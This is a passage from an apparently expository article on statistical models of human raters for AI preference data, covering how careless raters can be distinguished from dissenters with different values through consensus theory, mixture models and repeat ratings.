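A second ambiguity arises when a rater chooses at random. For this rater, c × (r(w) − r(l)) is zero for every pair, either because c is zero (they did not read the responses) or because the difference in reward is zero (they read carefully and liked both equally). Ghafouri and colleagues say that answers given without any underlying preference carry no signal. Such answers don't show which response is better, but the developer may also want to know how many people have a preference. Suppose 45 people prefer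 A, 15 prefer B, and 40 are indifferent and choose at random. If the developer removes those 40 as careless, it will conclude that 75% of people prefer A, when only 45% do.

The same thing happens with a rater who labels every response safe. One such rater clicks the button without reading, while another reads everything and believes that adults should be able to ask an AI system whatever they like. A severity model has no finite severity estimate for either of them, because a more extreme value always fits better. If the answer key contains some unsafe responses, MACE estimates that both have a competence of 0 and a 100% chance of clicking "safe" when spamming. A response that the second rater considered unsafe would separate them, but such a response may not be in the batch or may not exist at all.

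### When each rater may have their own values

The models so far assume one quality or reward for everybody. Suppose we instead let each rater have any reward function. Cal, the careless rater in the invented example, gave the six responses 4, 1, 4, 2, 5 and 2. We can now say that these were Cal's ideal ratings and that Cal reported them with perfect consistency. If each person rates each response once, the same explanation works for every rater, so the model fits the data perfectly without assuming any carelessness.

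Comparisons are nearly as flexible. If a rater's reward for the chosen response is 10 logits above the reward for the rejected one, that choice has a probability of 99.995% under the model. The only choices that rewards cannot fit this closely are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and a rater who never sees the same response in two pairs cannot produce a cycle.

This model fits better than any model that includes carelessness, so comparing their fit won't help tell carelessness from different values. But it can't predict Cal's next rating, because Cal's value for a new response could be anything. To make predictions, the analyst has to restrict the possible values, for instance by assuming that they depend on a few features of the response.

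Raters' habits can also make it impossible to determine rewards from choices alone. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers raters who have a default answer to each comparison and depart from it only as far as they pay attention. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then the default plus attention times the difference in reward. Suppose raters choose A 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. B could still be better by 2 logits. If attention is 0.5, the difference in reward contributes −1, and a default of 2 in favour of A brings the total to 1. The paper proves that any set of rewards can fit the choices in this way. More comparisons or a larger reward model would not help, because the default can offset any error in the rewards.

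The problem is worse when the data do not show who made each choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much anonymous comparisons leave open. They describe the answers to each comparison with three quantities:

- μ is the average preference, from −1 (everyone always chooses B) to 1 (everyone always chooses A).
- τ is persistent disagreement. If each person answered the same comparison many times, τ would be the variance between people's average answers.
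- α is the share of answers that would have been "neither", "tie" or a refusal if the form had allowed it. The form forces a choice, and the model assumes that these people toss a fair coin.

Anonymous votes determine only μ. τ and α can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². If A gets 70% of the votes, μ is 0.4, and all of the following populations fit these votes.

| Population | τ | α |
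|---|---|---|
| Everyone would choose A 70% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 70% always choose A and 30% always choose B | 0.84 | 0 |
| 40% always choose A and 60% have no preference | 0.24 | 0.60 |

A developer should respond differently to each population. It could average out the noise in the first, might serve two groups in the second, and should perhaps let people answer "no preference" in the third. But Saravanan and colleagues prove that for any two populations with the same μ, any test that uses anonymous votes to tell them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them, which is no better than a coin toss.

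Asking the same person twice would reveal τ, if the second answer is independent of the first, and allowing people to abstain would reveal α. Saravanan and colleagues caution that even then, persistent disagreement may come from different readings of the task rather than from values. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response also disagrees persistently if the layout stays the same.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot even establish which response has the higher average reward when people's rewards differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 logit and 30% prefer B by 5. A gets 51% of the votes, although B's average reward is 0.8 logits higher. The votes would be the same if everyone preferred A by about 0.05 logits.

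Asking people to choose the best of three responses can sometimes distinguish opposing preferences from no preferences when one comparison per person can't. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the people have one set of preferences and half have exactly the opposite set. If each person makes one comparison, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if nobody had any preferences. Now suppose each person instead chooses the best of three responses, with low, medium and high caution. Each step up in caution adds 2 logits to a response's score for half the people and subtracts 2 for the other half. This population chooses the medium response 12% of the time, while people with no preference choose it 33% of the time.

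Chidambaram and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, choices among three options reveal the whole distribution of preferences. However, they assume that everyone makes the same amount of random error. Someone who clicks without reading would appear in the estimated distribution as a person with no preferences, so offering three options does not separate carelessness from indifference.

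### Noise or taste?

Economists who model people's choices of products and travel routes have argued about a similar problem. Their models give each person a coefficient for each attribute, such as the time and cost of a journey. A person's taste is how much they care about each attribute. Their scale is how much their choices depend on the attributes the researcher measured, relative to everything else, so the choices of someone with a small scale look noisy. Some researchers argued that much of the apparent variation in taste was variation in scale, and they built models to estimate the two separately.

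Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, replied that this was misguided, because choices depend only on scale multiplied by taste. If one traveller's coefficients for time and cost are both half of another's, the first traveller may choose more randomly or may care half as much about both. The newer models often fit better, but Hess and Rose attributed this to the models' more flexible distributions for the product, so the better fit was no evidence that the models had separated scale from taste.

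*Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) explains that the "scale" parameter in these models captures any correlation between coefficients, whatever its source. If scale varies between people, all of a person's coefficients are large or small together, so the coefficients are correlated. But tastes can be correlated for other reasons. Among buyers of efficient appliances, people who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. Others dislike borrowing and want a rebate instead, which lowers the correlation. If the overall correlation is 0.3, we can't tell from the data how much comes from scale and how much from each of these other sources. A model with ten coefficients has 45 correlations between them, and the usual model of scale replaces all 45 with one parameter.

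Some differences in taste can still be detected. Scale multiplies all of a person's coefficients by the same amount, so it cannot change their ratios. If one rater gives accuracy twice as much weight as warmth and another does the reverse, a difference in scale cannot explain the disagreement, provided that each rater pays equal attention to accuracy and warmth. The ambiguity arises when a rater seems to care less about everything.

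Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, shows that a difference in scale between two groups can be identified if at least one coefficient is the same in both, but not if every coefficient may differ. One of his examples is a study of academic promotion in which published articles appeared to help men about twice as much as women. The cause could be unfair treatment, or more unmeasured variation in women's promotions.

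Which coefficient the analyst picks can decide the result. Suppose two groups of raters have these estimated coefficients:

| | Accuracy | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 1 |

If both groups care equally about caution, they are equally noisy, and Group 2 cares half as much about accuracy. If both care equally about accuracy, Group 2 is twice as noisy and cares twice as much about caution. Both accounts fit the data perfectly. Tutz suggests testing which coefficients differ and treating the rest as equal, which would favour the first account. But the test uses estimates that already mix how much a group cares with how noisy it is, so real differences in the two could cancel and make a coefficient look equal.

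Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) use a related model in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*. They give every rater the same reward function and multiply it by a scale that depends on the rater's characteristics, such as age or gender. They interpret the scale as rationality or expertise, and describe a rater with a scale of zero or less as non-expert or even adversarial.

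To identify the scale, they split it into a part to be estimated and a known part that is not zero everywhere. If the known part is 1, for example, the analyst can no longer double every scale and halve every reward, as long as the estimated part cannot reproduce the known part. This identifies the scale but doesn't show that it measures rationality. They motivate the model with a dataset of 1,500 people from 75 countries who differ in religion, education and employment. If one of these groups had a different view of what makes a good answer, the model could only represent the group's view as a smaller or negative scale, and so as less rational. Hess and Rose exempt models whose scale depends on measured characteristics from their main criticism, but they warn that such a scale can still be confused with differences in taste that the model leaves out. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct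 Preference Optimization* (2026), which also fits a scale to preference data, does not assume that the fitted scale recovers annotation noise, because disagreement can reflect vague tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

### What two fixed thresholds add

Other researchers attach the spread to the response instead of the rater. In a Gaussian reward model, people's opinions of each response follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. A response that divides people has a large s. The probability that someone prefers A to B is

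P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone cannot identify the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number.

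They also prove that two anchors are enough to identify both. Here an anchor is a fixed threshold on the scale, such as "acceptable" or "good", and not an item with an agreed rating. Let t₁ and t₂ be the lower and upper thresholds, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who place a response above each. Then q₁ = Φ((r − t₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − t₂)/s). If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to q₁ and q₂, we have two equations with two unknowns:

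s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

For example, if "acceptable" is set at 0 and "good" at 1, and 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean r and the standard deviation s are both 1. If 69% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so r is again 1 but s is 2. The two responses are equally good on average, but people disagree more about the second.

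We can know how much a response divides people without knowing why. A pool of careless raters and a pool of raters whose values differ could both produce a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation also includes any disagreement about what "acceptable" means. A bell curve also poorly describes two opposed camps with nobody in between.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four preference datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and got better reward models than with the alternatives they tried. Those datasets mostly lack labels such as "good" or "bad" for single responses, so the anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The thresholds were percentiles of the scores these models gave, which set a scale for the calculation. No group of people agreed that a response above the upper threshold was good.

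### Preferences and irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) presents the most general version of the problem. It divides a person into a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. It assumes an observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. The observer must work out p and R from this behaviour.

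Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof pairs an arbitrary reward function R with a planner p that ignores R and produces the observed behaviour.

A person's behavior can always be explained in three extreme ways: they want nothing and act from habit, they are perfectly rational and want exactly what they do, or they want the opposite and get everything wrong. Dee, for example, rates responses higher when they urge a teenager to be open with strict parents. Dee may have no view and click by habit, may value openness, or may value secrecy and always choose the response that Dee thinks is worse.

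A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the first and third explanations, though most people would reject them as far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. The three extreme explanations need little more than a program that reproduces the behaviour, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. A reasonable explanation, they argue, has to be longer because it also records which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. For instance, it would have to specify why an irrelevant number seems to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

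One objection to this last step is that the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour might itself work through realistic wants and biases, which would make the reasonable explanation about as short as the extreme ones. Another is that an argument of the same form would seem to show that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the step as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative support.

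The objection is weaker against the reversed explanation. Adding two minus signs turns any program for a person's wants and biases into one for the opposite wants and the opposite biases, and hardly makes it longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer either version. The same reversal swaps the majority and the adversary in competence models.

Another reply is that developers may not need to separate carelessness from values. They can train a model to predict which response Dee will choose without knowing why Dee chooses it. But they do need the distinction to correct a rating, because they have to know what the rater would have chosen without the mistake.

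Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can sometimes know what others want. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. In a later post, *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong considers how many such assumptions an algorithm would need. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases would be enough for it to interpret everything people have written about preferences. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work, and the algorithm goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond the labelled examples.

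Rater models contain normative assumptions. A program that starts every rater at a competence of 0.8 assumes that people mostly choose what they think is better and mostly agree about what that is. The first assumption is plausible for nearly any task, but whether the second is plausible depends on the topic.

### Assumptions that would separate Cal from Dee

Suppose everyone shares a standard on ordinary prompts, such as the one about the coffee stain, and each rater is as careful on contested prompts as on ordinary ones. The analyst can then estimate competence from the ordinary prompts and values from the contested ones. The table shows three raters who judge many pairs. In each pair, the majority's rewards differ by 2 logits.

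| | Agrees with majority, ordinary pairs | Agrees with majority, contested pairs | Competence | Own difference in reward, contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful dissenter | 88% | 12% | 1 | −2 |
| Less careful dissenter | 62% | 38% | 0.25 | −2 |
| Careless rater | 50% | 50% | 0 | Unknown |

For the less careful dissenter, the log-odds of agreeing on ordinary pairs are 0.5, and dividing by 2 gives a competence of 0.25. The log-odds on contested pairs are −0.5, and dividing by that competence gives a difference in reward of −2. This person holds the same view as the careful dissenter but expresses it less reliably. If half the pairs were contested, an overall competence score would be zero for all three.

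The result is only as reliable as the two assumptions. The method overstates the strength of a rater's views if they read contested prompts more carefully because those prompts matter to them, and understates it if they rush through them. It also cannot distinguish a dissenter from a rater who misunderstood the instructions for contested prompts and reversed the scale on all of them.

Several raters who disagree with the majority in the same way provide further evidence of different values if their errors are independent. A rater who clicks at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of opposing the majority on all ten contested pairs. If 15 people in a pool of 100 do so, random clicking is not a credible explanation. But a shared misreading of the guidelines, or a form that always shows the same kind of response on the left, could produce the same pattern without any difference in values.

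| Assumption | What it allows | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Linked design.** Raters share work, directly or through other raters. | The analyst can put all raters' severities on one scale. | Two pools share no responses, or only a few ratings connect them. |
| **Shared standard.** Everyone is judging the same quality. | The analyst can treat departures from the common view as severity or error. | People disagree about what is good, and dissenters look careless. |
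| **Competent majority.** Most raters tend to choose the better response. | The model can decide which side of a disagreement is right. | Most raters share a mistake, or the question has no right answer. |
| **Independent errors.** One rater's mistakes do not make another's more likely. | Agreement counts as evidence, and a shared pattern of dissent is unlikely to be random clicking. | Raters misread the same instruction or follow the same default. |
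| **Limited forms of value difference.** Values differ only on known topics, or raters fall into a few types. | The analyst can measure carelessness where values agree and values where they differ. | Values also affect the "ordinary" items, or a rater belongs to none of the types. |
| **Stability.** A rater's standard and carefulness stay the same. | Ratings from one time or topic provide evidence about another. | The rater gets tired, receives new guidelines, changes their mind or takes more care on some topics. |
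| **Assignment unrelated to quality.** No rater systematically receives better or worse responses. | The analyst can compare raters who share no work. | Experienced raters get the hardest cases, or raters skip tasks they dislike. |

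## Can models with several answer keys recognise dissent?

A model can limit how far values differ by assuming that raters belong to a few groups. Each group has its own answer key, and a rater's competence is how closely they follow their group's key. Suppose a third of a panel thinks, as Dee does, that a teenager should be open with strict parents. A model with a single key would give all of these raters low competence, but a model with two keys could give Dee high competence under the second key. Cal, who is careless, should score low under both.

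### Estimating competence without knowing the answers

Anthropologists often ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers or who knows them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed a way to estimate both from how often people agree, known as cultural consensus theory. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, assume that one key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person is equally likely to know any of the answers. A person with competence D knows an answer with probability D and otherwise guesses. If a question has L possible answers, two people i and j give the same one with probability

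P(match) = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ) / L

For true-or-false questions, the product of two people's competences is therefore twice their share of matching answers, minus 1. Three people form three pairs, which is enough to work out all three competences.

Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. Three of the students form three pairs, which gave matching answers to 27, 25 and 34 questions, so the products of their competences are 0.35, 0.25 and 0.70. The student in the first two pairs therefore has a competence of √(0.35 × 0.25 / 0.70), or 0.35, and the other two have competences of 0.99 and 0.71. Marking the tests and correcting for guessing gives 0.35, 0.80 and 0.80. Three pairs give only a rough estimate, but when all 41 students were included, the competences estimated from agreement correlated at 0.93 with those from marking.

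The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one. Most of the students thought the star of *Spartacus* was called Burton, so the estimated key contained the same error. A researcher can correct that error by checking the film's cast list, but has no equivalent source for whether a teenager should keep a secret.

### The test for a single key

Researchers can test the assumption of a single key with a factor analysis of the agreement between pairs of people. If everyone follows the same key, competence alone explains who agrees with whom, so the analysis should find one dominant factor, on which everybody has a positive value. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement it accounts for. For the students, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96, which is the pattern a single key should produce.

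Romney and colleagues also applied the test to people in a Guatemalan town who had classified 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. But when 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20% of the variance, and 11 of them had negative values on the first factor.

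That could have meant that the town had two groups, each with its own shared beliefs about remedies. To find out, the researchers analysed the 12 people with positive values separately, but these people did not share a key either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the town had no coherent set of beliefs about hot and cold remedies. Failing the test therefore shows that one key isn't enough, but not that two or three would be.

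### From one key to several

Anders and Batchelder extended the theory to several keys in 2012, for yes-or-no answers. They later did the same for ordered scales, such as scores from 1 to 5, in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the Ordinal Data Case* (2015). Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, describe a version for answers anywhere on a continuous scale:

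answer = a × (T + error) + b

T is the item's value in the answer key of the rater's own group. The error is larger for less competent raters and more difficult items. The terms a and b describe how the rater uses the scale. A severe rater has a negative b, and a rater who keeps to the middle has an a below 1. The model can therefore represent severity, centrality, inconsistency and a different standard together, which none of the examination models can do.

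The model also extends the factor test. Anders and colleagues prove that the correlation between two raters' answers is the product of each rater's correlation with their own key and the correlation between the two keys. If both raters correlate at 0.8 with their keys, their answers correlate at 0.64 when they share a key and at 0.32 when their keys correlate at 0.5. Several keys usually produce several large factors, so the analyst uses the number of factors before the eigenvalues level off to choose the number of keys, then checks whether data simulated from the fitted model have similar factors.

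However, counting factors can miss the starkest disagreement. If two groups have exactly opposite keys, the correlation between raters from different groups is −0.64, and a single factor explains the whole table. Raters in one group have positive values on that factor and raters in the other have negative values, which is why Romney and colleagues require all values to be positive as well as a large first factor.

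### Schools of thought

Tian and Zhu (2012), in *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, try to measure reliability without estimating any key. They assume that reliable workers agree with many others on most tasks, and that the answers to a clear task form a few tight clusters. For each task, they use the distance between two workers' answers to estimate the probability that the two belong to the same school of thought. Adding up these probabilities for one worker gives the expected size of that worker's group. They then look for the reliabilities and clarities that best fit

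expected group size = worker's reliability × task's clarity

They recruited 402 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for nine tasks. In three, workers marked which of 12 pictures contained sky, a building or a computer. In four, they counted objects in a picture, and in two they chose the six most beautiful of 12 pictures. Treating 12 pictures as one task helps expose careless workers, because someone who clicks at random will rarely give the same 12 answers as anyone else.

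Counting five people was the clearest task, with a clarity of 69.4. Marking pictures with sky had a clarity of 52.3, so a worker with a reliability of 5 should share a school with about 260 of the 402 workers on that task. To check the reliabilities, Tian and Zhu estimated them from the five tasks that didn't involve counting, then looked at the same workers' counts. In most comparisons, the counts of the most reliable workers varied much less than those of the least reliable. For a picture of 27 partly hidden apples, the ten most reliable workers averaged 26, compared with 22.9 for all workers.

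Counting the apples had a clarity of only 10.2, lower than either beauty task (12.4 and 11.8), even though only the counting task has a right answer. The clarity score measures how scattered people's answers are, but not whether the question is difficult or a matter of taste.

The reliability score has a similar limitation. One picture contained 65 small drawings of human figures, and some workers answered that it contained no humans, presumably on the defensible reading that drawings are not people. Tian and Zhu report that their method always ranks these workers below those who answered 65, because their group is smaller. They count this as an advantage over a rival method, which sometimes treated the smaller group as the reliable one, depending on its starting point. Their method does give a smaller group more credit than it gives random answers. But if two groups of 300 and 100 people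 disagreed on every task, members of the smaller group would get a third of the larger group's reliability score, however carefully they worked.

### Language models and national cultures

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used consensus theory to compare language models with people. They took World Values Survey answers from ten countries, sorted them into 12 subjects such as religion and corruption, and had ten language models answer the same questions as if they came from each country. With six prompts per model, this gave 60 sets of answers for each country.

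The models agreed with one another more than the people did on religion, corruption, and science and technology. The key estimated from the models' answers matched the one estimated from the people's answers on at least 80% of the questions about religion and corruption. On science and technology, the two keys matched on only 36% of the questions in the five more ethnically diverse countries and 48% in the other five. Strong agreement within a group is therefore poor evidence that its key represents the people it is supposed to describe.

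The models' agreement probably overstates the independent support for their answer key. The theory assumes that people answer independently, but five of the ten models came from the same family, Qwen, and each model answered six times.

The study also shows how easily a competence score can hide dissent. Pothugunta and Lalor estimate one key per country, even for the diverse countries, and warn that high competence means closeness to the majority's pattern, not better cultural knowledge. But high competence doesn't always mean closeness to the majority, because their formula takes the absolute value of each respondent's position on the first factor. A person who gave the opposite of the majority's answers would get the same competence as a person who followed the majority, and the calculation of the key would then give the dissenter's answers a large weight. Respondents with opposite views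 may be rare in these data, but taking the absolute value removes the signs that would have revealed them.

### Two groups of annotators

In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators label the same 3,000 Italian social media comments about immigration as racist or not. Each annotator labelled between 379 and 1,575 comments as racist, and Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39.

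Their model places each comment on a separate scale of racism for each group of annotators:

P(annotator labels the comment racist) = Φ(λθ − γ)

Here θ is the comment's position on the scale of the annotator's group, with an average of 0. The discrimination λ measures how strongly the annotator's labels depend on that position, and γ is the annotator's threshold. An annotator with a high threshold labels a comment racist only if it is high on the scale. Because severe raters give lower scores, this annotator counts as severe, despite being more tolerant of the comments. The model is nonparametric in the sense that the program estimates the number of groups along with everything else.

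The model divided the annotators into two groups, one of six and one of four. The groups' scales correlated at 0.60, so they mostly agreed about which comments were worse. Severity did not explain the division. Annotators 1 and 9 were in the same group because their labels followed a similar order, although their thresholds were 2.03 and −0.09. Annotator 1 would label an average comment "racist" 2% of the time, and Annotator 9 would do so 54% of the time. For a comment one unit higher on their group's scale, those figures rise to 29% and 96%. Annotators 9 and 10 had almost the same threshold, but the model put them in different groups because their labels followed different orders.

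A developer would want to separate severe raters from raters with a different standard in this way. The comments that divided the groups also contained more political vocabulary, which fits the idea that the groups disagreed about where opinion ends and racism begins. But Cucco and colleagues did not measure the annotators' attitudes separately, and the annotators had similar social backgrounds, so the evidence that the groups hold different values is indirect. Cucco and colleagues also had far more data per person than most projects collect. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for example, each worker received 26 comments.

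The model assumes that every label is a genuine judgment. Cucco and colleagues suggest adding two parameters for each annotator, one for labelling comments racist at random and one for missing obvious racism, for instance because of fatigue.

### Groups hidden in comparisons

Groups are harder to find when each person makes only a few comparisons. As Chidambaram and colleagues showed, one choice between two responses per person can't reveal two groups with opposite preferences, while one choice among three can. Their result applies to people who give different weights to known features of a response, such as accuracy and warmth, and add those weighted features up. It also requires the following:

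- Each person chooses among at least three responses.
- The responses a person sees do not depend on that person's preferences. Random assignment achieves this, but letting raters write their own prompts might not, since people may ask about what they care about.
- The responses vary along every feature, including by small amounts. If accurate responses were always warm as well, nobody could tell which feature people valued.
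- Extremely large weights are rare enough for the averages of the weights, their squares and their higher powers to determine the distribution.

Choices between two responses can also be enough if each person makes many of them. With d features, the proof requires at least d comparisons that differ in independent ways. It also requires the probability of each choice, which cannot be determined from a single answer, so the number of choices needed in practice would be much higher.

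If there are only a few types of people, even a few choices per person help identify each person's type. Chidambaram and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a provisional language model for each type and calculates how likely each person's choices are under each model. It uses these probabilities to assign people to types, retrains each model mostly on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats the process. Suppose two types are equally common, and on every pair of responses one type picks A 80% of the time and the other picks A 20% of the time. After one choice of A, there is a 20% chance that the person belongs to the second type. After five choices of A in a row, the chance is about 0.1%.

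In a simulation, each imaginary user had one of three personalities and made a single choice, picking the phrase that best suited that personality. The second personality was the exact opposite of the first. The table shows how accurately the trained models predicted choices.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
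| Groups, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Groups, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True personalities known, more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

A third option helped with the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to the last row remained. Some of the gain may have come from the extra information in each choice, since the winner beats two phrases instead of one. The proof shows that unlimited data would reveal the groups, but an algorithm may still fail to find them in a data set of ordinary size.

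### A lone dissenter

Suppose Dee is the only person on the panel who thinks teenagers should be open with their parents. Romney and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for informants who "know" answers that differ from the key, and say that data on preferences need other models.

Allowing more keys does not solve the problem. Suppose Dee's answers correlate at 0.2 with those of a rater who correlates at 0.8 with the majority's key. By the rule for correlations, Dee's correlation with Dee's own key times the correlation between the two keys must equal 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8). Dee may follow a very different key perfectly (1 × 0.25) or follow the majority's key badly (0.25 × 1). The data fit both explanations equally well, and more answers from Dee would not change that. If the analyst gave Dee a private key, the same reasoning would justify giving Cal one.

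A second person with Dee's key would help. If both followed it closely, their answers would correlate strongly, whereas two people who were merely careless would not agree.

### A group too small to detect

A handful of dissenters may still be too few to produce a visible factor. The students' general knowledge test gives a rough idea of how many are needed. The correlation between two students' answers averaged 0.30, and the factors after the first, which were probably noise, had eigenvalues of up to 2.71. If n of the students had followed an unrelated key just as closely, they would have added a factor with an eigenvalue of about 1 + 0.3 × (n − 1). Six such students would give an eigenvalue of 2.5, which would not stand out from the noise, while ten would give 3.7, which probably would.

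An analyst who failed to spot the six, who made up 15% of the panel, would fit one answer key and conclude that those six knew little. More questions would help here, because noise factors shrink as the number of questions grows. The difficulty with a small group is finding its members. Once researchers know who belongs to it, they don't need many members to recover its key. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine people with an average competence of 0.7 can settle at least 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence.

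### Spammers who share a pattern

Fifteen people who click "safe" on every response always agree with one another. The formula for matches therefore makes the product of any two of their competences 1, which gives each person a competence of 1. A model with several keys would put them in a group whose key is "everything is safe" and might rate them as the most competent people on the panel. The error comes from treating agreement as a sign of shared knowledge. That is reasonable when people's mistakes are independent, but these people are all taking the same shortcut. Tian and Zhu note that their first assumption fails if workers collaborate to cheat.

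An analyst who read the key would probably be suspicious of it. But 15 careful people who found nothing unsafe could have the same key, and the model would describe both groups in the same way.

### Different allies on different issues

Most of these models place each person in only one group. Suppose one camp favours cautious medical answers and privacy for teenagers, while the other favours frank medical answers and openness with parents. Jo wants frank medical answers and privacy for teenagers. If there are 20 yes-or-no questions on each issue, Jo matches each camp's key on 20 of the 40. Correcting for guessing gives a competence of 0 under either key, so the model scores Jo as someone who answers at random.

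The algorithm that Chidambaram and colleagues propose gives each person a probability of belonging to each type, but this doesn't help Jo. A probability of 50% means that Jo is equally likely to be either type, not that Jo agrees with each type on half of the issues.

Adding a key for Jo's combination works if enough people share it, but each additional two-sided issue doubles the number of keys needed. Three issues need eight keys and ten need 1,024, and most of those keys would describe groups too small to detect.

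A simpler approach is to sort the questions instead of the people. *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling* presents a model that infers classes of items and gives each worker a separate error matrix for each class. In a simulation with four classes and two types of worker, it got 3.75% of the labels wrong, compared with 9.38% for majority voting and 12.5% for the Dawid–Skene model. Such a model could represent Jo as reliably siding with one camp on medicine and the other on privacy. It could also separate Dee from Cal, because only Dee's agreement with the majority depends on the topic. But it still assumes one true label for every item, so it would describe Dee's principle as a predictable mistake.

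## What extra data would tell careless raters from dissenters?

A model with several answer keys can identify a dissenter only if other raters share the dissenter's key. If Dee, the dissenter in the invented example, shares a key with no one else on the panel, the developer needs another kind of data. The simplest is a second set of ratings of the same responses.

### Two ratings of the same response

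Suppose Dee and Cal, the careless rater, see the six responses again a month later, in a new order and without their earlier scores.

| | O1 | O2 | O3 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, first time | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dee, second time | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cal, first time | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Cal, second time | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Dee's two sets of scores have a correlation of 1, and Cal's have a correlation of −0.17. A random shuffle of Dee's six scores would have a 1 in 180 chance of putting them all in the same places.

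Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and other American psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, explains why repeats help when ratings of new responses don't. It divides each score into parts:

score = average + item + rater + rater-by-item + noise

The item part of a rating is how good the response is, and the rater part is the rater's leniency or severity. The rater-by-item part is the rater's own reaction to that response, which would stay the same if they rated it again, while noise would change. If every rater scores each response only once, the data contain only the sum of the rater-by-item part and noise. A remaining variance of 1.0 could be 0.8 rater-by-item and 0.2 noise, or the reverse. Single ratings of more responses would measure the 1.0 more precisely but wouldn't separate the two.

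Two scores from the same rater for the same response differ only by noise, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the variance of the noise. This estimate is 0 for Dee and 2.3 for Cal. The total variance of Cal's scores is 2.4, so nearly all of their variation is noise.

However, the rater-by-item part doesn't measure dissent directly. A rater who gives every response a 3 is always too generous to bad responses and too harsh on good ones, so their departures from the panel are perfectly stable. Even Cal's departures from Ana's scores correlate at 0.34 between the two occasions, because Cal ignored the same differences in quality both times. Analysts should therefore check that the rater's own scores vary with the content and that the same variation recurs.

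Asking the same raters to score a response again is a poor way to make its average score more precise. With a personal variance of 0.8 and a noise variance of 0.2, the average score from five raters has an error variance of 1.0/5, or 0.20. Asking the same five people again lowers it to 0.8/5 + 0.2/10, or 0.18, while asking five new people lowers it to 0.10. A developer only needs enough repeat ratings to learn about the raters.

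*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division to machine learning labels. It warns that the parts are hard to separate when a project has few raters or few repeats.

### How well people agree with themselves

Raters can give stable ratings and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Yet the correlation between annotators was 0.69 for judgments of form and only 0.45 for judgments of meaning. A change in points and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but the small changes suggest that much of the disagreement about meaning was stable.

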